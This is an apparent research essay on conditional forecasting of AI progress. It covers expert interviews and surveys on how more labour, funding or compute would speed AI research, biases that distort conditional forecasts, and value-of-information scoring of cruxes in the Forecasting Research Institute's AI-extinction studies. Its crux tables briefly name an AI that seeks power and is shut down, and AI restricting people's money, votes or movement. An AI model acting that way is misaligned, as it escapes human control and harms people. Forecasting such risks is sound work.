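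Another change is better use of the same chips, and the five researchers disagreed enormously about its effect. Researcher 5 thought that eliminating bugs would make experiments 5% faster, while researchers 3 and 4 said 2 to 5 times faster. Researcher 3 thought that allocating people and chips better could speed up a whole project 10 to 100 times, but researcher 4 said it didn't matter very much. One participant doubted that near-optimal experiments would be much better than "what competent researchers already do". Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing them well could matter a lot. Much of the disagreement about the overall pace therefore seems to be about how wastefully laboratories use their chips today.

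The separate estimates don't always match the overall one. Researcher 5 expected overall progress to be 3 to 10 times as fast, but the four gains they estimated multiply to a speedup of only about 1.4 to 1.5. The rest would have to come from work that needs few chips, such as fine-tuning specialised models, or from sources the interview didn't cover.

Davidson's bottleneck formula gives similar results. In the formula, 900 times the labour with the same computing power makes progress about 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and about 5 times as fast if ρ is −0.4. This agreement is weak support, because the interviews and the formula start from the same idea about what limits research.

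Forethought found its five participants through its interviewers' professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviewers first asked what bottlenecks would arise, which may have encouraged participants to dwell on them, although the script left it to the participants to bring up computing power. Several participants objected that a company with that much labour would use it to earn money for more chips or to design better ones, so computing power wouldn't stay on its old path. The participants answered in early 2024, when none of them had worked with AI systems that could do much of a researcher's job.

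### Unlimited computing power

In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences how much progress would speed up if all researchers had unlimited computing power (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019). They received 164 complete responses from 406 invitations, and 51.2% of participants expected the pace of progress to at least double.

These answers can't be used to estimate a power-law exponent. With any positive exponent, infinite computing power would make progress infinitely fast, so anyone who expected a finite speedup must have had another bottleneck in mind. The published total also combines people who expected the pace of progress to double with any who expected it to become a thousand times as fast.

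The same page of the survey showed a chart on which the computing power used to train leading systems doubled every 3.5 months, or grew 11-fold a year. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the combined forecast gave this trend more than a 75% chance of lasting another ten years, which would have multiplied computing power by about 20 billion. Training compute for frontier language models has grown only about fivefold a year since 2020. The participants misjudged how fast computing power would grow, so there is some reason to be cautious about their views on its effects.

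Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a thought experiment with a trillion times as much computing power, rather than an unlimited amount. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated a 70% chance of transformative AI within five years in that case.

Converting that answer into an exponent would require Christiano's forecast for a world without the jump, but it can be translated into the fixed-requirement model. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the jump equals 12 years of growth, so a 70% chance within five years of the jump corresponds to a 70% chance within 17 years on the baseline. At the faster recent rate of 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, it corresponds to 70% within about 12 years. The remaining 30% covers futures in which even a trillionfold increase isn't enough within five years, presumably because something other than computing power is missing.

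### What would more money buy?

How researchers would spend more money can also show what limits them. In 2022, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the United States for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, and asked what they would spend the money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled (*Resource Democratization*, 2024). About half (52%) would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. Roughly a fifth would buy computing power, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

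Respondents' other answers were consistent with this. 90% rated talent as very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, while 52% gave large amounts of computing power that rating. Over the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of computing power, although 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

A preference for hiring doesn't mean that labour has the larger exponent. Suppose a project spends $80,000 on chips, with an exponent of 0.4, and $20,000 on staff, with an exponent of 0.2. An extra 1% of chips costs $800 and speeds up the project by 0.4%, while an extra 1% of staff costs $200 and speeds it up by 0.2%. An extra dollar spent on staff therefore speeds up the project twice as much as one spent on chips, even though the exponent for chips is twice as large.

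The CSET survey also covers a very different group from Forethought's five. Two-thirds of those who completed it worked in universities, and the 533 full and partial responses were from less than 2% of the people on the contact lists. CSET reports that respondents who used more computing power were more likely to make it their first priority. Frontier companies use the most, so both results could be right, with talent limiting the typical researcher and computing power limiting those whose work is most likely to determine a timeline.

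Gelles and colleagues also asked what had driven the past decade's progress and what would drive the next decade's. For the past decade, 59% of respondents strongly agreed that computing power had, more than for any other factor, but only 40% strongly agreed that it would drive the next decade's progress. For better algorithms, the figure rose from 31% to 53%. Respondents answered in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the results may not reflect what researchers expect now.

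The oldest of these studies, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), considered much larger sums of money. It surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. Participants estimated when AI would reach several milestones with ordinary funding, and again with $100 billion a year. With ordinary funding, the median participant gave AI a 50% chance of passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass as human) by 2040. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), the extra money moved the dates by only a few years. Because of a typing error, some participants had read $1 billion instead of $100 billion.

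*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), an earlier summary by the same team, gives the participants' reasons. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. Several expected the money to slow progress, because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration. Goertzel and colleagues consider this scepticism sincere, since the participants stood to gain from more funding. But many participants feared that the money would be badly targeted, and researchers who expect it to go to rival approaches don't stand to gain from it.

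None of the quoted reasons involves computing power, which much of the money later went to. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's computing power and OpenAI's share of the world total suggest that the world's AI chips were worth roughly $100–150 billion by late 2025.

The 2009 answers don't yield a reliable exponent because the baseline funding is unstated, so the size of the increase is unknown. If the field had been spending $100 million a year, $100 billion would have been a thousandfold increase. Moving a date from 31 years away to 27 would then imply an exponent of only 0.02.

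### The answers on one scale

The answers that can be converted are below, with the pace each implies after a larger increase. The middle interview answer is the median of the five speedups, each based on the shortest period that researcher discussed.

| Answer | Exponent | Pace with 10 times the input | Pace with 100 times the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, low end of the interview range | 0.10 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
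| Labour, middle interview answer | 0.18 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Researcher effort, 2022 survey | 0.42 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Labour, high end of the interview range | 0.44 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| Funding, 2022 survey | 0.62 | 4.2 | 17 |
| Dataset effort, 2022 survey | 1.0 | 10 | 100 |

The four rows about labour are the most comparable. The survey's exponent is near the top of the interview range, which is expected if returns diminish faster than under a power law. The interviews are probably the better guide to large increases because the participants actually thought about one. If the interview range is right, ten times the labour would move a milestone from ten years away to between about four and eight years away. The date would move less if the workforce was going to grow quickly anyway.

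The last two rows are also extrapolated from a halving, and shouldn't be taken literally. No respondent said that a hundred times as much work on datasets would make AI progress a hundred times as fast, and hardly anyone would believe it.

The table doesn't include computing power, although people ask about it more often than any other driver. Researchers have said what would have happened if computing power had become cheaper more slowly, and what would happen if it were unlimited, but neither answer gives the effect of having ten times as much.

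## Which biases distort the answers?

The exponents for labour and funding are calculated from respondents' numbers, with no correction for bias. But people make predictable errors when they reason about probabilities, growth and imaginary situations, and some of these errors are much larger than the likely effect of a tenfold change. Psychologists found most of these errors in other tasks, such as diagnosing patients or guessing quantities. Only a few researchers have compared conditional forecasts with known answers.

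### Conditional forecasts with known answers

History happens only once, so we can rarely tell how far a condition should have moved a forecast. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing 24 AI language models on simulated worlds, which could be rerun as often as needed. One simulation was a strategy game with five competing civilisations. The researchers paused each game at turn 60 and replayed it 1,000 times from there to find the true probability of each event. They asked the models to forecast an event, told them one true fact about what happened after turn 60, and asked them to forecast the event again. The correct second forecast was how often the event happened in the replays where the fact was true.

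When the fact should have moved the probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. They were much worse at judging how far to move. The size of their updates varied widely between types of question, with no consistent tendency to overshoot or undershoot, and on average the second forecasts were no more accurate than the first. The scores imply that the second forecasts were typically about 34 points from the truth, while the facts typically changed the true probability by only about 12 points, so most of the error was already in the first forecasts.

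Models did better when the changed assumption was an intervention. In a simulated epidemic, Lee and colleagues added one sentence to the question, stating that 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models in this comparison forecast new infections more accurately than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. The researchers had requested the lowest available reasoning setting, so the models can probably do better in both simulations. People may make different mistakes from the models.

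Economists' forecasts usually depend on an assumed path for interest rates, so when that path changes, the rest of the forecast should change too. Berge, Chang and Sinha (2019) checked whether it did in three sets of American forecasts, including those of the Federal Reserve's staff, and found no strong evidence of systematic bias. But these economists revise their forecasts several times a year and soon see what happens. Nobody gets that kind of practice with tenfold jumps in computing power. Expertise without such practice may not help much. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues asked PhD students, academics and policy practitioners to predict the results of a field experiment, and the predictions were inaccurate.

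### Underestimating exponential growth

People tend to extend an exponentially growing series in something closer to a straight line. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed participants a pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years and asked what it would be five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so the answer is roughly 22,000. In such experiments, they often found that two-thirds of participants gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Participants typically extrapolated as if the exponent were less than a fifth of its true size, according to Wagenaar and Timmers's summary of the earlier result in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*.

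People still underestimated exponential growth during a real epidemic. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast, in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked participants how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose almost in a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%.

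The same month, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) tested the bias on a conditional question. The 459 participants, students at Swiss universities, imagined a country with 974 infected people. Cases would grow by 26% a day, or by 9% a day if the country took measures such as social distancing. Some participants read these growth rates, and others the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days. Some estimated numbers of cases, and others how long the country would take to reach a million.

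| What participants estimated | Correct answer | Median from growth rates | Median from doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, no measures | About 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases after 30 days, with measures | About 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases avoided | About 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days to a million cases, no measures | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Days to a million cases, with measures | 80 | 90 | 80 |
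| Days gained | 50 | 60 | 50 |

Knowing about the bias wasn't enough to prevent it. In the groups that estimated cases, more than 80% of participants expected other people's answers to be too low, but most of them still gave answers that were too low.

A forecaster with this bias underestimates growth and so overestimates how much time a tenfold jump saves. The time saved is the size of the jump divided by the yearly growth rate, both measured in orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold jump saves one year. Someone who assumes threefold growth will say about two years, and someone who uses only a fifth of the exponent will say five.

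AI researchers probably make smaller errors than students, partly because they often see growth on logarithmic charts, where a steady growth rate appears as a straight line. But these charts don't reliably prevent errors. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, predictions from logarithmic charts came close to the target, while those from ordinary charts were much too low. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, participants underestimated future growth on ordinary charts but overestimated it on logarithmic ones, and many misread the small marks on the logarithmic axis.

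Better evidence supports asking for dates and giving doubling times. A question about computing power that grows 2.5-fold a year could add that it doubles about every nine months. It may also help to use the inverse quantity, which falls as the original rises. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found considerably less error with falling series, although only about a quarter of their participants extrapolated them correctly. For AI, the obvious falling series is the price of a fixed amount of computing.

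### The form of the question

The largest known distortions in AI forecasts come from small differences in how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, some respondents were asked how many years it would take for machines to have a given chance of doing every task, and they put the 50% point 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and they put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. They don't know which form is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally and got a combined 2023 estimate of 24 years.

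The two forms of the question produced answers 17 years apart. By comparison, under the fixed-requirement model, a tenfold jump in effective compute brings the forecast date forward by about seven months at recent growth rates, or by a year if effective compute grows tenfold a year. Even if the number of researchers determines the pace of progress and e is 0.3, having ten times as many researchers would only halve the wait, as changing the form of the question did.

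The gap between "all tasks" and "all occupations" is even larger, at about 70 years, and it exceeded 60 years in all three surveys. The missing instruction about disruption may not be the only cause. From testing the questions, Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Respondents may also have thought the occupations question was about when employers would *adopt* the machines, although they were told to consider only whether the machines were feasible.

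A survey that asked for a baseline in one form and a conditional forecast in another would therefore mostly measure the effect of changing the form. A baseline from an earlier survey is also unsuitable, because the combined date for "all tasks" moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Asking the same people for both forecasts, in the same form and on the same day, avoids both problems. Better still, the organisers could randomly assign people to one of the two forms and check whether the condition shifts forecasts similarly in both.

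### Reversing the condition

The evidence for the remaining biases comes mainly from tasks other than conditional forecasting. It is a good reason to look for these biases in conditional forecasts, but any estimate of their size there is mostly a guess.

P(A|B) and P(B|A) sound alike but can be very different. Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, studied how physicians interpret mammograms. In his problem, 1% of the women have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without. A woman with a positive test therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. According to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, 95 out of 100 physicians said the chance was between 70% and 80%. They had apparently reported something close to the chance of a positive test given cancer, instead of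 the chance of cancer given a positive test.

A forecaster could make the same mistake with computing power. Out of 100 imagined futures, computing power rises tenfold in 40, the milestone arrives by 2035 in 20, and both happen in 16. If computing power rises tenfold, the chance of the milestone is 16 out of 40, or 40%. But she may think, "We could hardly get there by 2035 without that much computing power", and say 80%, which is the chance that computing power rises if the milestone arrives (16 out of 20). Without the tenfold rise, the milestone arrives in 4 out of 60 futures, or about 7%, so she would report a difference of 73 percentage points between the two cases instead of 33.

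A magic change has no probability of its own, so there is nothing to reverse in this strict sense. But a respondent may make a similar error by considering whether the milestone *needs* ten times the computing power instead of whether that much would be enough.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage recommend counting cases, as a physician who knew no statistics would. She might have seen 1,000 patients, 10 of them with the disease. If 8 of those 10 had a certain symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990, then 8 of the 103 patients with the symptom had the disease. In their experiments, participants without statistical training solved up to half of the problems in this form. In a later study, physicians answered correctly 46% of the time (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1999).

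The average benefit of using counts is smaller. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which 4% of participants solved Bayesian problems stated in probabilities and 24% solved them when stated in counts. In their own study, many participants who received counts converted them to percentages and got stuck. An interviewer should therefore ask for every answer as a number of futures out of 100 and do the division herself.

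### Anchoring on the baseline

An expert who has just given a baseline date will probably use it as the starting point for her conditional date. If she stops adjusting at the first date that seems plausible, she'll adjust too little. Epley and Gilovich demonstrated this in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001). They asked Americans in what year George Washington became president. Many people don't know, so they start from 1776, when the country declared independence, and adjust upwards. The average answer was about 1780, and the correct one is 1789.

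Suppose an expert's baseline is 20 years, and careful thought would lead her to 10 years with ten times as many researchers. If she moves only 60% of the way, she says 14. This four-year error reduces her implied exponent from 0.30 to 0.15, so anyone who extrapolates to a hundredfold increase in researchers will predict that progress becomes twice as fast instead of four times as fast.

Experts may not err in this direction. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage report that Edwards, a pioneer of this research, concluded in the 1960s that people revise their beliefs too little in response to evidence. Later researchers found cases in which people revise too much, because they ignore how rare something was in the first place. The language models in the strategy game didn't consistently stay too close to their first forecasts either.

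Epley and Gilovich later found that warning people about anchoring, or paying them for accuracy, led them to adjust further from starting points they had thought of themselves, but not from ones the experimenter supplied. This suggests letting experts produce their own baseline instead of showing them someone else's. If the questions are asked in random order and the conditional dates vary with that order, anchoring is a likely reason.

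### Insensitivity to scale

People often judge a situation by its general character and neglect its size or duration. Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) gives an example from a forecasting tournament during the Syrian civil war. Ordinary forecasters gave Bashar al-Assad's regime a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance of falling within six. If the risk were the same in each quarter, 40% over three months would mean 64% over six. The forecasters presumably answered an easier question, such as how shaky the regime looked, and gave little weight to the length of the period. Superforecasters gave 15% for three months and 24% for six, much closer to the 28% that a constant risk would imply.

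In another well-known experiment, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that such answers express an attitude towards the issue in dollars. People also have limited budgets and may think about what a fair contribution would be, so their answers needn't rise in proportion to the number of birds. The Assad example is cleaner evidence because budgets don't limit probability estimates.

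An expert who is insensitive to quantity would treat a question about computing power as if it asked whether "a lot more" would help. She might say that the milestone would arrive three years sooner with ten times as much and also three years sooner with a hundred times as much. An expert who expects a bottleneck could give the same answers, so we would need to ask for their reasons to tell the two apart. It also helps to ask about a doubling. If an expert again says three years, either she expects the bottleneck to begin by the time computing power doubles, and should be able to name it, or she isn't paying attention to the numbers.

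Asking one person about several sizes makes the scale hard to overlook, but it may only make her answers look orderly, since anyone can see that a hundred should have a larger effect than ten. The superforecasters' result suggests that skill and practice help, but Tetlock and Gardner's comparison doesn't show which of the superforecasters' habits was responsible.

### Vivid and detailed futures

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked some participants to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group was then more inclined to predict the victory it had imagined. Imagining can also affect behaviour. In Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), about 47% of householders who had imagined using cable television later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who had only read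 about it, though this may reflect a stronger desire for cable as much as a stronger belief that they would subscribe.

Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of such studies, attributes the effect to temporarily treating a hypothesis as true. The person then interprets the evidence to fit the hypothesis and finds it hard to go back. Answering a conditional question requires treating the condition as true in the same way. An expert who has spent ten minutes imagining a world with a national AI project may well overestimate the chance of such a project. An interviewer who needs that probability should therefore ask for it before the conditional forecasts.

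Lee and colleagues asked models to forecast events in a city simulation. The events had an average true probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. If people overestimate rare conditions in the same way, they will give those conditions far too much weight when they apply the law of total probability.

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely than it is. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports a test that Tversky and Kahneman gave to 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension, because it includes the suspension. Yet the average estimates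 were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the combination. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension that the first group may not have thought of. Discover's *What Happens When Medical Physicians Miscalculate Probabilities* describes the same error in a survey of 215 physicians who judged patients' prospects.

A related effect appears when people judge the parts of a whole separately. The course notes *PO 4700* cite an experiment from Tversky and Koehler's 1994 paper on support theory, in which 196 Stanford students each estimated the percentage of American married couples with a given number of children. The number, from 0 to 9, was the last digit of the student's telephone number. The true percentages can't add up to more than 100%, but the average estimates for the ten numbers added up to 199%. Each student presumably focused on couples with the number of children in their question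 and thought too little about all the others.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes a similar bias among political experts. When they worked through detailed scenarios, they assigned too much probability to too many of them, and the totals rose well above 100%. The effect was stronger in open-minded experts who drew on many ideas, even though they were usually the better forecasters.

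A question about computing power can bias the answer if only the conditional half describes how the milestone might be reached. Suppose an expert gives the milestone a 35% chance by 2035 with ten times the computing power. The interviewer then asks her to consider three routes to it: larger models, more experiments and huge numbers of AI workers. She treats them as separate possibilities and gives them 20%, 20% and 15%, for a total of 55%. If the interviewer lists no routes for the baseline, the extra 20 points will look like an effect of computing power.

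Listing obstacles can have the opposite effect. Before the researchers gave such late dates for the automation of all occupations, they considered four specific occupations and tried to name one that would be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them how many separate things machines would have to do, but nobody has tested whether it explains the gap.

The usual remedy is to make people consider the alternative. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had participants write down reasons why their chosen answers might be wrong, and their confidence then matched their accuracy better. For a conditional forecast, the expert should explain how the milestone could arrive and how it could fail to arrive, both with the extra computing power and without it. If she gives probabilities for separate routes, she should include "none of these" as an option and make sure the probabilities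 add up to 100%.

### Refusing or softening the premise

Some people reject a premise they find absurd, while others accept it but change it into something more believable. The participants in Forethought's interviews who doubted that computing power would stay on its old path said so, but researchers running an online survey can't tell when a respondent has silently changed the scenario.

In logic experiments, people struggle to set their beliefs aside. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, told participants to assume that some premises were true and to judge whether a conclusion followed. Participants accepted 89% of the believable conclusions that followed, but only 56% of the unbelievable ones. They also accepted 71% of the believable conclusions that didn't follow. People who have agreed to a premise may therefore reject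 its consequences because they sound wrong.

The size of the error depends on what the respondent does with the premise. Under the fixed-requirement model with tenfold yearly growth, someone who turns a hundredfold jump into a tenfold one will say that it saves one year when she ought to say two. Someone who refuses the premise altogether may just repeat her baseline. If 30 out of 100 experts do that, and the others expect a shift of four years, the average will be 2.8 years. Nobody could tell the 30 from experts who sincerely think that extra computing power would make no difference. (A similar ambiguity affects the surprising number of 0% and 100% answers in the survey about halved inputs.)

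A survey can detect softening by following the condition with a question that has a known answer. For example, it could ask how much computing power there will be in two years, compared with today, if computing power is ten times a baseline that grows 2.5-fold a year. Anyone who has accepted the premise should say about 60 times as much. The survey should also offer "I can't answer on this assumption" as a separate choice from "no difference".

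It may help to present the condition openly as make-believe. Dias and Harris (1988) gave young children premises that the children knew to be false, such as that all cats bark. The children reasoned from these premises more successfully when the experimenter introduced them as part of a pretend game. Experts on AI may not respond as young children do, but they may find "at midnight, every data centre has ten times as many chips" easier to accept as fiction than as a forecast that somebody seems to believe.

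### When do the errors cancel?

Subtracting one date from the other removes an error that adds the same number of years to both, but errors can take other forms. In these invented cases, an expert without any bias would give a wait of 20 years on the baseline and 16 years with ten times the input:

| Error in the answers | Baseline | Ten times the input | Years saved | Conditional wait as a share of the baseline |
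|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Both waits are 5 years too long | 25 | 21 | 4 | 84% |
| Both waits are half as long again | 30 | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| She moves only halfway from her baseline | 20 | 18 | 2 | 90% |

An error that multiplies both waits by the same factor changes the number of years saved but not the ratio between the waits. For example, if asking about fixed years simply doubles every wait, the two forms of the survey question would produce different shifts in years but the same percentage change. Similarly, if a bias doubles the odds of the milestone both with and without the condition, forecasts of 10% and 20% become 18% and 33%. The difference grows from 10 points to 15, but the odds with the condition are still 2.25 times the odds without it.

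Errors from anchoring, insensitivity to scale and softening the premise don't cancel in either measure, because they arise from the condition and the baseline answer contains no matching error to subtract. Errors from vivid detail don't cancel either if the interviewer provides the detail only for the conditional question.

Underestimating growth distorts forecasts for a fast epidemic more than forecasts for a slow one. In the study by Schonger and Sele, the median participant who worked from growth rates gave 39% of the true number of cases for the slow epidemic and only 1.5% for the fast one. The difference between those two medians is 10,000 cases, about a hundredth of the correct difference. Asking directly for the number of cases avoided made the underestimate slightly worse. Among participants who answered that question first, about two-thirds of those given growth rates and three-quarters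 of those given doubling times gave a smaller number than the difference between their own later estimates. When participants estimated times instead of cases, the errors were small, and the median estimate of days gained equaled the difference between the median times for the two epidemics.

For AI, it seems best to ask for two dates and report both the difference between them and the ratio of the two waits. Nobody seems to have asked researchers the same conditional question about AI in both of the survey's forms, so it is unclear whether the 17-year gap would shrink, double or vanish when one date is subtracted from the other. A survey could test this by randomly assigning the form and asking each person two extra questions.

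## Which conditions explain why experts disagree?

Two experts can give different forecasts because they expect different events or because they disagree about what effects the same event would have. Conditional forecasts show how much of the disagreement comes from each source.

Suppose Ana gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and Ben gives it 26%. An interviewer asks them both about a national AI project that some government might start by 2030:

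| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a national project | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of the milestone with a project | 70% | 50% |
| Chance of the milestone without one | 20% | 20% |
| Overall chance of the milestone | 50% | 26% |

Ana and Ben differ by 40 points on the probability that a project will start. On average, they think a project would add 40 points to the chance of the milestone (Ana says 50, Ben says 30), so their disagreement about whether it will start accounts for 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16 points of the 24-point gap between their forecasts. They also differ by 20 points on how much a project would add. Their average probability that a project will start is 40%, so this second disagreement accounts for 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or the other 8 points.

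By 2030 Ana and Ben will know whether a project has started. If it hasn't, both will forecast 20% and they will no longer disagree. If it has, Ana will forecast 70% and Ben 50%, and they will be almost as far apart as they are now.

Ana and Ben at least agree that a national project is worth asking about. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* points out that people often think in different basic concepts. For example, someone who believes in a general "institutional competence" will treat questions about how governments handle two crises as nearly the same, while someone else will think both are essential. The paper suggests that each person put her own probabilities into the other's list of conditions and see what forecast results.

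### How much is an answer worth?

Ana and Ben could discuss hundreds of conditions, so they need a way to pick the important ones. Researchers call a question that would change someone's mind a crux. The Forecasting Research Institute scores cruxes by their value of information, which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) define in *Conditional Trees* as the amount by which a person expects the answer to move her forecast. They measure each move with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no outcome U and a crux c, this gives

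VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U)),

where D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The result is in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. For Ana, moving from 50% to 70% is worth 0.119 bits and moving from 50% to 20% is worth 0.278 bits. She gives a project a 60% chance, so its value of information is 0.6 × 0.119 + 0.4 × 0.278, or about 0.18 bits.

The most a forecaster could learn is the outcome itself, which is worth one bit to someone at 50% and much less to someone who is already nearly certain. McCaslin and colleagues therefore report each score as a percentage of the person's own maximum. The question about a national project scores 18% for Ana and 6% for Ben.

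A question about an event that would change a forecast a lot can still score low if the event is unlikely. If Ana gave an event a 2% chance, and it would raise her forecast from 50% to 95%, the question would score only 1.5%.

Mutual information compares the joint probabilities of U and c with what they would be if U and c were independent. It is zero if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. When a person's forecasts obey the law of total probability, mutual information equals the value of information. When they don't, the formula above for the value of information also counts the contradiction as information. For example, someone might forecast 50% overall, but 60% whether or not a project starts. They evidently think the project is irrelevant, but the formula still gives the question a score of 2.9%.

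*The promise of conditional forecasting* accepts this deliberately. That is reasonable for one person thinking a problem through, but it would be a nuisance in a survey, where many of the contradictions are probably careless. McCaslin and colleagues asked for only three of the four probabilities, which fix the fourth, and prompted people to revise impossible combinations. (The code published with *The promise of conditional forecasting* labels its results as bits but uses base-10 logarithms, so they are only 30% as large as they should be. Percentages of the maximum aren't affected if both figures use the same base.)

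A question can be informative for two people without bringing their views closer together. The institute therefore also measures the value of discrimination, which is how much their disagreement is expected to shrink once they learn the answer. The calculation requires a single probability for the crux, so the institute uses the geometric mean of the two people's odds. For Ana and Ben, this gives a 38% chance of a project. In percentage points, their expected gap after 2030 is 0.38 × 20, or about 8 points, down from 24. The value is negative if learning the answer would probably drive them further apart.

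### Asking experts for their own cruxes

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether interviewing experts for this purpose would produce better questions than forecasting websites do. They chose human extinction caused by AI before 2100 as the outcome, defining extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the project's interviewers spoke with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each.

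Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then named events that would change it substantially, usually at three successive dates. The events form a conditional tree, with a branch for each combination of outcomes and a revised probability of extinction at the end of each branch. The team turned the events into 75 precisely worded questions.

Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each of the 75 questions. The team made a shortlist from those ratings and the opinions of colleagues who knew the experts' views well. The same eight superforecasters then had about 20 minutes for each shortlisted question. In the end, 13 of the interview questions and 10 popular questions about AI from the websites Metaculus and Manifold each received full ratings from seven or eight people.

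Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions that would be settled later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

One superforecaster had a large influence on the first result. The top question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would be keeping many people from their money, from voting or from moving about freely. Its average score was 3.55%, but this person's score was 25% and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. They gave the event only a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of their estimated extinction risk therefore came from scenarios in which the event happens. Without their answer, the ratio of nine would be about six.

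The comparison also favours the interviews because it sets a shortlist chosen largely for high scores against website questions that people had chosen because they were fun or important in themselves. Still, the shortlisting wasn't very effective. A question about AI systems buying things on their own, which the team had drawn at random from the bottom half of the list, came second among the 2030 questions when experts rated them.

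Eleven experts who were worried about AI rated the shortlisted questions too, with four to six people answering each one. Their average probability of extinction was 17%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters, and different questions mattered to them:

| Event | Score among superforecasters | Score among experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI restricts many people's money, votes or movement by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
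| Specialists say extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap, by 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that was seeking power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| High spending on AI but poor signs for safety, by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AGI that is demonstrably aligned, by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

With so few people, none of the differences between questions within a group was significant. In the last row, however, the two groups' forecasts moved in opposite directions. If there was no aligned AGI by 2070, the experts multiplied their probability of extinction by 1.5 on average, and the superforecasters multiplied theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. The experts presumably imagined an unaligned AGI. The two groups were therefore probably forecasting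 under different conditions, which is easy to miss from the scores alone.

### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

All eight superforecasters had already spent a long time arguing with experts who were worried about AI. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven "concerned" participants, all experts in the field, started with a median probability of 25% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, started with a median of 0.10%. After eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

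The institute doubts that misunderstanding caused the disagreement. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

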